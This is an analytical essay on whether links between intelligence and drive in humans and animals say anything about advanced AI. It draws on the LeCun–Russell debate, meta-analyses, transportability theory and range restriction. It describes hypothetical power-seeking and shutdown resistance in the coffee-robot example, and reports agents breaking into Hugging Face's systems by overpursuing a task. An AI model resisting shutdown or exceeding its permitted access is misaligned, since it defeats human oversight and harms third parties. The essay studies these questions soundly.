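# Whether links between intelligence and drive in humans and animals are evidence about AI

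## The argument from people and animals to AI

People who want to predict how advanced artificial intelligence will behave have few minds to learn from, mostly those of humans and other animals. So they often argue by analogy, expecting intelligence and motivation to go together in machines in a similar way to how they do in the minds they know. Intelligence here means capability, or how well a person, an animal or an AI system can solve problems when it applies itself fully. Motivation means drive, the strength with which a mind starts, sustains and resumes the pursuit of goals, whatever they are.

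People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same analogy. Some find it reassuring because the cleverest people are not, as a rule, the most powerful or ambitious, so a very clever machine need not be ambitious either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in May 2026 that "the physicists are not running the world", and in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) he suspects that extreme power is even less closely linked to abstract reasoning than to height. Others find the analogy alarming because every intelligent animal wants things, such as food, safety and mates, so an intelligent machine will presumably want things too, and its wants may clash with ours. The essay *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?* gives a short version of this second argument, saying that it is hard to imagine a human without purposes because intelligence and goals "go together" in humans.

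Both observations can be true, because the reassuring argument is based on differences between members of one species and the alarming argument is based on what they all share. Everybody might have strong drives, for example, even if clever people's drives are no stronger than other people's.

### LeCun and Zador's article

The best-known statement of the reassuring view is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short 2019 article in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They find the confusion understandable, since intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. But LeCun and Zador define intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge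 and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which also help an animal dominate others without making it want to.

Intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection had already wired those two goals as instincts into the nervous systems of "even the simplest organisms". AI systems have no such history. They never needed a survival instinct, so, according to the argument, they have none, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

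LeCun and Zador conclude from animals that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone; the females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador add that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They therefore consider an accidental AI takeover unlikely and think that worrying about it distracts from weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

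The claim that intelligence brings no goals with it is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* puts it, two equally smart entities "can have totally different aims, or none at all". The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds a given process is likely to produce.

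LeCun and Zador need an answer to that open question, and their point about evolution does not quite provide one. AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, so LeCun and Zador infer that these systems will not protect themselves or compete with people. That follows only if natural selection is the only way such behaviour can arise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection in a public exchange after the article appeared, which is archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off. If the robot is capable enough to see this, it has a reason to prevent being switched off, even without a survival instinct or a liking for power. The general claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means is called instrumental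 convergence. LeCun replied, roughly, that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it so simple an objective without safeguards.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout later complained that both sides had missed the real issue, which is how likely it is, given some beliefs about an AI system's possible objectives, that seeking power serves them or that the system learns to seek power. That seems right, because an example like the coffee robot shows that power-seeking doesn't require a dominance instinct, but not how often it will occur.

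Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the premise about evolution. Human Progress reports his view that competition between companies and between militaries already amounts to natural selection among AI systems, and that it will favour selfish ones. If he is right, AI systems are now subject to the process that gave animals their drives.

LeCun and Zador's reasoning is also in tension with their evidence. They say that AI is a special case because it did not evolve, yet much of their evidence comes from elephants, orangutans and people who seek office, all of which are products of evolution. If AI's different origin stops us from inferring that it will want to survive because animals do, it should make us just as wary of inferring that AI will live without dominance because clever animals can. The animals could still serve as counterexamples, since one intelligent species without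 a dominance drive, whatever its origin, is enough to refute the idea that intelligence *always* brings one. But refuting that idea is far from enough to predict what a particular kind of machine will do. Elephants and orangutans are also imperfect counterexamples, because the males of both species are intelligent and do fight for dominance or for mates. If testosterone is what matters in mammals, we would still need to know what, if anything, plays that role in an AI system, which has no testosterone.

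LeCun has restated the view many times, not always with the same argument. He told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that the link is "not even true for humans", or else Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful; the blog post *AI, domination, and moral character* reproduces the remarks. On Twitter he pointed out that political and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. He also described humans as having evolved drives for dominance or submission and said, as Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* reports, that "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate." The 2019 article claimed that AI is safe because evolution gave it no drives, whereas the Twitter claim is that AI will be safe because engineers will give it the right ones. The Twitter claim depends on whether engineers can do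 so, which examples from humans and animals, such as Einstein and elephants, cannot settle.

LeCun still held this position in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models, in July. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. In Seoul some days later, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The claim about present systems does not depend on evidence from animals or people, and it weakens as the systems improve. Quanta Magazine's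 *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) has a similar general outlook. According to its summary, tales of AI systems with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

### Three meanings of "drive"

LeCun commented that the agents in the July incident only did what people had asked of them. If he is right, they broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, by pursuing a task too far, without any wish to dominate anybody. The lack of a dominance instinct, which was the whole ground for reassurance in 2019, did not prevent the break-in.

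The mistake here comes from the word "drive", which has three meanings in these debates. It can mean effort and persistence, which is the only sense used in this discussion. It can mean power-seeking, the pursuit of control, resources or status, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. It can also mean coherence, or how well behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. The three often occur together in ambitious people, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse, but evidence about one may be worthless as evidence about another.

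LeCun cites Einstein as a brilliant man who did not seek to rule, which is fair, if anecdotal, evidence about power-seeking. But Einstein also worked for about eight years on the general theory of relativity, through several failed versions. That persistence makes him an example of great intelligence accompanied by strong drive.

The elephant example has a similar problem. Males fight for dominance and females do not, which is evidence about an appetite for rank. It does not suggest that females put less effort into finding food or protecting calves. It also has no bearing on power-seeking as a means, as with the coffee robot, because a hormone that makes rank attractive in itself is irrelevant to an agent that wants control only to get something else done.

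In *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones, two psychologists who have studied how personality relates to ability, describe a person who feels compelled to clean the desk before starting a more important task. Such a person may work tirelessly, but not on what they themselves consider most important, so they would score high on effort and low on coherence. A chess program is the reverse case, because every move serves the single goal of winning, but the program starts no games on its own and has no goals outside the game.

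The 2019 article rests on evidence about only one of the three, power-seeking, and mostly about power-seeking for its own sake. Patel's argument is narrower still, since it concerns who *gets* power. He attributes power to authority and to the trust of many people who cooperate. He says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has, but argues that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding is not a direct route to those skills. A commenter on the post replied that one system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run in thousands of copies that work together, which no human genius can do. Neither Patel nor the commenter addresses whether intelligence makes anyone *want* power.

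### How closely ability and drive go together in people

Psychologists have measured the human side of the analogy, so there is no need to rely on anecdotes about physicists. Their measure is the correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that tells how far two traits rise and fall together across the members of a group. To compute it, express each person's score on each trait as a distance above or below the group's average, in standard deviations (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread). Multiply each person's two distances, then average the products:

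*r* = average of (*z*<sub>ability</sub> × *z*<sub>trait</sub>)

If able people tend to be high on the trait, most products are positive and so is *r*. If there is no linear tendency either way, the products cancel out and *r* is near 0. A correlation of .10 means that people one standard deviation above average in ability are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation above average in the other trait. If scores follow the bell curve and you pick two people at random, the more able one will also be higher on the trait about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At .30 the figure is about 60%. Stanek and Ones follow a convention by which .10 is a small effect, .20 a medium one and .30 a large one.

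Individual studies of this kind often have small samples that are far from random, so researchers combine them. As *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains, a meta-analysis typically averages the correlations from many studies, giving larger samples more weight, and can then correct for known faults, such as noise in the tests, which makes two traits look less related than they are. Stanek and Ones corrected for noise but not for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation in a group that varies little in one of the traits.

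The *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* draws on research from 1925 to 2013. Its results for general mental ability, meaning overall performance across many kinds of mental test, are in the appendix by Stanek and Ones (2023), *Intelligence-Personality Relations*. Conscientiousness, the broad trait of self-discipline and organisation, correlates .01 with ability across 345,165 people. The correlation is .04 for both achievement striving (69,656 people) and persistence (27,551 people). Among traits related to power-seeking, it is .06 for ambition (46,473 people) and .11 for dominance (418,630 people). By these numbers, people with higher ability are hardly more likely than others to be strivers, and only slightly more likely to be domineering.

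Industriousness, with a correlation of .32 across 383,960 people, would be a serious exception to the pattern if the result held up. But more than nine tenths of those people come from Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students in 1960. When Stanek and Ones left it out, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to .13 across the remaining 29,414 people, and they estimate that the true value in most settings lies between -.11 and .36. (The correlation for dominance barely changed, from .11 to .10.) The definition may also inflate the number, because Stanek and Ones count being resourceful and competent as part of industriousness, along with being hard-working, and competence is close to what the ability tests measure.

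The direction of influence is also unclear. Industriousness correlates most strongly with acquired knowledge, such as reading comprehension and mathematics achievement, and Stanek and Ones suggest that industrious people put more effort into learning. Its correlation with fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, is only .03, though that estimate comes from just 2,080 people. So some of the link may exist because hard work raises test scores, rather than because intelligence increases motivation.

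The relation is also close to zero in other collections. Clearer Thinking found correlations of -.06 between IQ and industriousness and -.04 between IQ and conscientiousness in its own study. It also cites three meta-analyses whose figures for conscientiousness range from -.06 to .02. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), a meta-analysis of conscientiousness and six narrower traits, found a statistically significant relation to ability only for order and achievement striving.

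This helps LeCun and Zador somewhat. Their remark that power-seekers are rarely the smartest people is weak evidence, because it would be true under almost any correlation. The very smartest people are few, so they are a minority in nearly every group selected by some other trait. The measured correlation is much better evidence, and it suggests that, among people, more intelligence brings little extra appetite for dominance. But it doesn't show how much drive people have, since doubling everyone's drive would leave all these correlations unchanged.

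### How a language model comes to be

Whether the human numbers are evidence about machines depends partly on how machines acquire their abilities and behaviour. The current debate centres on language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human text. Each prediction slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and after enough adjustments the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Next comes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by experts. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and those that lead to higher reward become more likely. LeCun himself describes this stage in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. The model produces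 many outputs, people rate them, and the parameters shift so that good outputs score higher than bad ones. If the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it without a human rater. Developers now apply the same method to long tasks, in which a model must take many steps with software tools before it earns any reward.

During training, nothing has to survive or reproduce as an animal does, and to that extent LeCun and Zador's point about evolution stands. But pretraining uses text by people, who have drives and write about them constantly, and reinforcement learning on tasks rewards completing them. Either could lead a language model to act in a driven way, even though it never evolved instincts.

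### Two objections

There are two main reasons to doubt that the human and animal evidence carries over, and they bear on different halves of the analogy.

Drives may vary little within a species. All healthy humans eat, seek safety, care what others think of them and pursue plans over years. If even the least driven person is strongly driven compared with the range of possible minds, then a correlation among humans only compares very driven people with slightly more driven ones. A correlation near zero would then be weak evidence about minds that differ far more, which would weaken the reassuring argument based on figures such as .04 and .11.

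The other objection is that drives came before intelligence. LeCun and Zador supply its main premise, that the simplest organisms already have survival goals. Every intelligent animal descends from unintelligent animals that already had drives, so it would have drives whether or not intelligence tends to produce them. This makes the alarming argument much weaker, because the pattern behind it may reflect a common inheritance. But it doesn't show that machines will lack drives, since a language model doesn't share that ancestry and isn't a blank slate after training on human text and on tasks.

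## When a correlation in one population is evidence about another

Both objections concern the inference from a pattern in one group of minds to a prediction about another. Toxicologists make a similar inference when they test chemicals on rats, as do governments when they copy a policy from abroad. Statisticians and philosophers of science have therefore worked out much about when such inferences are safe, and most of it applies to intelligence and drive.

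### Three levels of comparison

Large dogs tend to die younger than small ones. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span* reports that Saint Bernards live just over eight years on average and Chihuahuas more than ten. Across species, however, maximum lifespan rises by about 16% on average with each doubling of body mass. A Saint Bernard weighs roughly 25 times as much as a Chihuahua, so anyone who applied the rule for species to these two breeds would expect the Saint Bernard to live about twice as long.

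Like big dogs, big mice die younger than small ones, as *Relationships among Development, Growth, Body Size, Reproduction, Aging, and Longevity* notes, although larger mammals generally live much longer than mice. In *Birth mass is the key to understanding the negative correlation*, Fan, Olbricht and colleagues (2016) used data from 90 breeds to argue that large dogs die younger because of the energy needed for growth. Puppies of large breeds are born small relative to their adult size, so they have more growing to do.

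Cancer also helps show how a correlation can change sign between populations. Among dogs, deaths from cancer increase with body weight, probably because a larger body needs more cell divisions and each division can introduce a harmful mutation. But larger species do not appear to die of cancer more often than smaller ones, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* attributes this to the stronger defences against cancer that larger species seem to have evolved. Those defences presumably differ much less between two dogs than between a mouse and a whale. So a comparison among dogs mostly measures the effect of size itself, while a comparison among species also includes the effects of whatever evolved alongside size.

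Intelligence and drive could behave in the same way. Here are invented scores for three species with three animals each:

| | Least able animal | Middle animal | Most able animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | ability 1, drive 3 | ability 2, drive 2 | ability 3, drive 1 |
| Species B | ability 4, drive 6 | ability 5, drive 5 | ability 6, drive 4 |
| Species C | ability 7, drive 9 | ability 8, drive 8 | ability 9, drive 7 |

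Within each species the correlation is -1, perhaps because a clever animal finds its food with less effort. Across the species averages it is +1, perhaps because species whose food is hard to get evolved both more cleverness and more persistence. Across all nine animals it is .80. Within a single animal, ability could rise without any change in drive. For example, the middle animal of species B could go from 3 to 5 in ability as it grows up while its drive stays at 5.

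All three results are correct, but they describe different relationships, and confusing them leads to bad predictions. Someone who studied only species A would find that drive falls by one point for each additional point of ability, and would predict a drive of -4 for an animal with an ability of 8. But the animal in species C with that ability has a drive of 8.

The right comparison for a more capable AI model depends on how it became more capable. Giving an existing model more time to think, or better tools, is like one mind gaining ability. Two models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points are rather like individuals of one species. But a new generation of models usually differs from the previous one in size, training text and rewarded tasks, so the change looks most like a step from one species to another, since species differ in many inherited ways at once.

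This is a problem for the reassuring argument, because the near-zero human correlations come from comparing individuals of one species. The alarming argument is at least based on comparisons between species, but all of those species evolved, so anyone making it still needs a reason to expect the same pattern in AI, which did not evolve.

### What the two populations have to share

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the conditions for carrying a finding from one population to another, which they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way at any given age in both cities, the researchers can combine the results from Los Angeles with the ages in New York:

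*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if somebody sets the treatment to *x*. On the right, *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability measured in the Los Angeles trial for age group *z*, and *P*\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. Suppose the treatment cures 50% of young people and 10% of old people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, it cures 38% of them overall. If only 40% of New Yorkers are young, it will cure 26% there. Because the difference between the cities is known, it is easy to correct for.

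The correction can go wrong when the measured variable is a stand-in for something else. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which goes along with age but has no influence on the treatment or its outcome. If skill levels differ between the cities because ages differ, the overall result from Los Angeles needs correcting before it is applied to New York, but if the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn earlier in life, it holds without correction. The data on skill, treatment and outcome can be the same in both cases. Researchers therefore have to know why the cities differ, which is what Pearl and Bareinboim mean when they call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

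Intelligence tests raise the same problem for AI. A person and a language model can get the same score on a reasoning test, just as a New Yorker and an Angeleno can have the same language skill at very different ages. The score is a proxy for whatever produced it, which may be quite different in the model. So we can't assume that a model that scores 130 on an IQ test is as driven as people who score 130.

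To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing carries over. They developed the method mainly for experimental results, but say it can also carry statistical findings between observational studies. The correlation between ability and drive is one such finding.

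How much a difference between populations matters depends on what kind of difference it is. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that populations can differ in how common something is, in how strongly it acts, or in whether it acts at all. Reweighting, as in the age example, only corrects for how common something is. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one place by giving them time to review, but harm pupils elsewhere because classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Knowing how many pupils in the second place take extra lessons would not correct the prediction. Likewise, if people just vary less in drive than other minds do, we may be able to correct for that, but training an AI could also change how intelligence affects drive, or remove the effect altogether.

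Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because warning that two populations may differ sounds prudent, while stating what they share invites criticism. Debates about AI have plenty of such warnings, but it is more useful to say which mechanism people and machines would have to share for a correlation in one to be evidence about the other.

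### A causal diagram for intelligence and drive

In a simple version of the diagram, evolutionary history affects both intelligence and drive, which may also affect each other over time.

| Arrow | In people and animals | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary history to intelligence | Natural selection favoured brains that solved problems | Training takes its place |
| Evolutionary history to drive | Natural selection built in hunger, fear and the like | Training takes its place |
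| Intelligence to later drive | A clever mind sees more goals within reach, and more means to them | Possibly the same |
| Drive to later intelligence | Persistent people practise more and so learn more | Mostly missing, since developers decide how much a model trains |

Evolutionary history is a common cause of intelligence and drive, and a common cause can make two things be correlated even if neither affects the other. Hot weather increases sales of both ice cream and fans, but giving away ice cream would not sell more fans. Evolutionary history could entirely explain the association between intelligence and drive across species.

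People share nearly the same evolutionary history, so it cannot explain why one person is cleverer or more driven than another. A correlation between intelligence and drive among people has to come from one affecting the other, or from genes and upbringing that affect both. The near-zero correlations suggest these influences are weak or cancel out. For example, a clever person may see more goals worth pursuing but need less effort to reach any of them. If a machine had only one of those tendencies, its intelligence and drive would be related even though people's are not.

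Training replaces the processes that produced intelligence and drives in animals, so both variables get a marker in Pearl and Bareinboim's scheme. That leaves the direct effect of intelligence on drive as the best candidate for something animals and AI share. The coffee robot shows how this effect might work, since an animal or a person could reason the same way. But such reasoning explains only how intelligence might add to a drive an agent already has, not how the agent came to pursue anything.

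The replacement is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Training may itself be a common cause of ability and goal pursuit, and evolution still affects models indirectly because they learn from text written by people who evolved.

### The extrapolator's circle

To be confident that intelligence affects drive in the same way in people and machines, a researcher would need to know how it affects drive in machines, and would then no longer need the evidence from people.

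LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, made this point against medical experiments on animals. If researchers knew enough about a human disease to be sure that an animal was a good model of it, they would already know much of what they hoped to learn from the animal. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

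LaFollette and Shanks (1995) argue in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* that outward similarity is not a good guide to underlying mechanisms. For example, cats, rats, pigs and humans can all break down phenol, a toxic compound, but they do it differently. Humans process 80% of it by one chemical route and 12% by another. Rats use the same two routes about equally, for 45% and 40%, while pigs process nearly all of it by the route that humans hardly use. Even rats and mice, which are close relatives, gave the same result for only 70% of the substances tested for causing cancer. Similarly, an animal and an AI agent might both work at a problem for hours, but because of different underlying mechanisms.

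A good track record does not solve the problem either. Suppose rats and humans had reacted alike to 80% of the chemicals tested so far. LaFollette and Shanks object that we could expect 80% agreement on new chemicals only if the old ones were representative, and that judging this again requires knowing the mechanisms. The alarming argument relies on such a record, because every intelligent creature so far has had drives, but all of those creatures were animals and may not be representative of AI.

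Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. His main example, described in detail in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers could not ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. So they looked at metabolism, where species are especially likely to differ. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as rats did. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without knowing the whole path from poison to tumour in humans.

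Steel adds that a late stage can be especially informative if every effect has to pass through it. If the poison's influence reaches that stage in humans too, any differences at earlier stages were not enough to block it.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that the method supports the conclusion that a cause matters in the new population but does not reveal the mechanism there, since several mechanisms can produce the same statistics. Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much with prediction. In the aflatoxin case, researchers already had data on people who had been exposed to aflatoxin and had developed liver cancer. They were trying to find out whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was also common in those populations. It is harder to predict the effect of something that has not happened yet. If nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region,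 statistics from that region cannot show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them.

The stage most likely to differ is the source of the drive, which is hunger, fear and pleasure in an animal and parameter adjustments in a model. Any drive also has to pass through a late stage, which is how the mind behaves when a task becomes difficult, including whether it carries on, gives up, or returns after an interruption. Researchers can observe this stage directly in existing models. They can also retrain a model differently and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child. The circle is therefore much less of a problem for existing models than for human medicine, but the human evidence is also less needed there for the same reason. Future models are the harder case that Khosrowi describes, and today's models are probably a closer comparison for them than people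 are.

### The rocket analogy

Participants in an online forum debated whether intelligence and goals are independent in humans, and whether the answer has any bearing on AI. One participant thought it had very little, because humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, and a correlation among them would mainly reflect how they happen to be distributed within that region.

Others pointed out that people with higher IQs are less likely to have criminal convictions, which might suggest that intelligence makes for better behaviour. A critic accepted the correlation but refused to extend it to superintelligent machines. The critic's analogy was that big rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones start-ups build, but this doesn't show that a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger would be safe.

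The reply was that the correlation in rockets has an obvious explanation. Big rockets are expensive to lose, so their builders test them more. Nobody tests clever brains more than other brains, so the correlation in humans must have some other cause. According to this reply, anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in AI needs to explain why they are not independent in humans.

The analogy is convincing because we know the explanation: testing makes big rockets safe, and a huge rocket built in a hurry would not have had that testing. The reply is right that the human correlation needs an explanation too, and that explanation might apply to machines. But until somebody finds it, we have no more reason to assume the correlation holds for machines than to assume it doesn't.

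The participants offered several explanations for the negative correlation between intelligence and crime. Clever people tend to earn more, so they have less need to steal, but this doesn't apply to a machine that isn't paid. They are also better at finding legal solutions to their problems, which could carry over to AI. Or they may get caught less, which would be worrying in a machine. The correlation could therefore be reassuring about AI, worrying or irrelevant, depending on its cause. It is also a correlation with lawbreaking, which is not the same as drive.

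The argument from the size of the space of possible minds is weaker than it looks, because training, like evolution, does not pick minds from that space at random. Training reaches a small region of the space, and if that region is close to the human one, evidence from humans could be useful however large the rest of the space is.

### Humans as working examples

Alignment researcher Alex Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope make the best case for taking human evidence seriously. They argue that humans are the only large sample of general intelligences with values, and that researchers who want to give AI systems particular values have paid too little attention to how people get theirs.

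Their example is an AI that wants there to be as many diamonds as possible. Theorists had suggested schemes for building one based on idealised mathematical agents. It is unclear whether any such scheme could work. But some people do care about diamonds, so some process must turn a newborn baby into an adult who cares about them, whether or not anyone understands it yet.

According to Turner and Pope, evolution gave people a way of learning rather than a genetic wish for diamonds, and people form their values by learning from experience. They expect the first AI systems with general intelligence to form values in a way that is closer to this than to the workings of an idealised agent. If they are right, training is best compared to one person's learning rather than to the evolution of the species. The relevant human evidence would then be about how drive changes as a person learns, which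 correlations between adults don't measure.

Turner and Pope want to find the mechanism in humans before extrapolating from them, as Pearl and Bareinboim's theory requires. They reject, for example, the inference that slightly superhuman machines will probably turn out well because people and dogs mostly do.

Critics replied that the mechanism may depend on circumstances that machines will not share. People are roughly equal in power, for instance, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might not have learned to care about others. Another critic compared the proposal to announcing that nuclear forces hold a lot of untapped energy, which is true but does not help anyone build a reactor. Defenders of the approach pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can.

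Applied to drive, the argument shows that a mechanism can exist. People pursue goals for decades that they did not evolve to have, such as proving theorems or collecting stamps, so a mind can acquire strong and lasting goals by learning. This weakens LeCun and Zador's inference from AI's lack of evolved instincts but does not refute it, because human learning builds on inherited hunger, fear and pleasure, and people are no evidence that it would work without these. LaFollette and Shanks distinguish between a good source of hypotheses and a good means of testing them. Humans are an excellent source of hypotheses about how a learning system might come to want things, but those hypotheses have to be tested on AI systems.

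Humans also provide little evidence about how often a process that creates intelligence creates drive as well. Billions of people are a huge sample for studying how people differ from each other, but they all come from a single evolutionary history. For this question they count as one case, or perhaps a few if other clever animals count separately. Even if only 5% of such processes led to driven minds, there would be a one in twenty chance that the only one we could observe was among them.

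## If all humans have strong drives: the effect of low variation

Even if humanity is only one case, differences between people could still show whether drive rises with intelligence. One objection is that people vary too little in drive for this comparison to reveal much.

Natural selection gave every healthy human hunger, fear, curiosity and some concern for status, because ancestors who lacked any of these left few descendants. In an online debate about intelligence and goals in humans, one commenter argued that people differ so little in training and environment that their goals would look much the same whether or not goals depend on intelligence. The commenter called human goals "overdetermined", presumably because each of several causes would be enough to give people the same goals. If that is right, intelligence and drive could be correlated among minds in general and still look unrelated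 among people.

The US Army came across the same effect during the Second World War, when it let 1,036 soldiers train as pilots regardless of their scores on its aptitude tests (Carretta and Ree, 2021, *Correction for Range Restriction*). Among all 1,036 trainees, every test predicted success in training. But when researchers looked only at those who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some of the tests did not seem to predict success, and one had a negative correlation with it. People who all score well are fairly similar in aptitude, so other differences between them have more effect on who passes.

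### How much a narrow range can hide

Psychologists have a formula for how much range restriction weakens a correlation. Let *r* be the correlation between drive and intelligence in some wide population of minds. Let *u* be the spread of drive among humans, measured as a standard deviation, divided by its spread in the wide population. If humans differ from the wide population only in covering a narrower range of drive, the correlation among them will be

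*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The psychologist William Revelle, in *rangeCorrection*, gives the same formula in the other direction, for estimating the wide correlation from the narrow one.

The formula for *r*′ follows from measuring both traits in standard deviations of the wide population, which makes the variance of intelligence (its standard deviation squared) equal to 1. Of this variance, *r*² goes along with differences in drive and 1 − *r*² does not. Narrowing the range of drive shrinks the first part to *r*²*u*² and leaves the second unchanged. The squared correlation is the share of the variance that goes along with drive, which is now *r*²*u*² / (*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²), and its square root is *r*′.

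The online textbook chapter *Direct Selection* has real data to check this against. In a sample of people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, the scores correlate .66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is about half as large (*u* = .51), and the correlation is .43, compared with the .41 that the formula predicts.

Now suppose that drive and intelligence correlate .6 among minds in general and that people vary a quarter as much in drive as those minds do. Then

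*r*′ = (.25 × .6) / √(1 − .36 + .36 × .0625) = .15 / .814 ≈ .18

That is a large drop, but .18 is still well above the human correlations of .01 for conscientiousness and .04 for achievement striving and persistence. Reducing .6 to .02, which lies between those figures, requires a *u* of about .027, so drive would have to vary about 37 times as much in the wide population as it does among humans. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

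| Correlation among humans | Wider spread of drive needed to hide a correlation of .3 | Wider spread of drive needed to hide a correlation of .6 |
|---|---|---|
| .01 (conscientiousness) | 31 times the human spread | 75 times |
| .02 | 16 times | 37 times |
| .04 (persistence) | 8 times | 19 times |
| .13 (industriousness, without Project Talent) | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

So to hide a strong link this well, people would have to be nearly identical in drive compared with other minds, not just more alike. A modest link is easier to hide, and the higher figure for industriousness is much easier to explain.

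### Do people differ little in drive?

*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, by the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), gives the classic argument that all humans have strong drives. A complex adaptation, such as the eye or the system that produces fear, needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needed ten particular gene variants and half the population carried each of them. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and most of that person's children would not inherit the full set. Selection can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone has. Tooby and Cosmides compare the body to a car engine, which stops working if one part is radically redesigned and the others aren't changed to match.

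This is a good reason to think that all healthy people have drives such as hunger and fear, but not that these drives are equally strong in everyone. An engine can tolerate a slightly larger or smaller part, and Tooby and Cosmides expect people to vary in the same way. Everyone has a stomach of the same basic design, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity. Similarly, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, while some people inherit a "shorter fuse".

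They suspect that much of this variation is a by-product of defence against parasites. A parasite adapted to one person's proteins will do less well in a neighbour with different proteins, so selection favours chemical variety even where it favours a uniform design. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan but made of wood, brick and stone, so that termites from the wooden house cannot spread to the others. Some of the chemical variety could affect how easily a drive switches on, even if the drive itself did not require people to differ.

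If everyone in a study has some drive, the study can measure how the strength of that drive varies with intelligence. It cannot measure a correlation between intelligence and having any drive at all, because having a drive does not vary among the participants. Studies of healthy people therefore cannot show whether intelligence makes a mind more likely to want things in the first place.

It is harder to say how much that strength varies. Twin studies typically attribute 40 to 50% of the differences between people on personality tests to genetic differences. This percentage, the heritability, measures the share of the differences that comes from genes, not how large the differences are. Genes could account for half of the differences between people even if those differences were tiny. A trait can also have low heritability even though genes build it. Having two legs, for example, has a heritability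 of practically zero. Personality questionnaires don't show how large the differences are in absolute terms either, because people who call themselves hard-working are comparing themselves with other people, not with other animals or chess programs.

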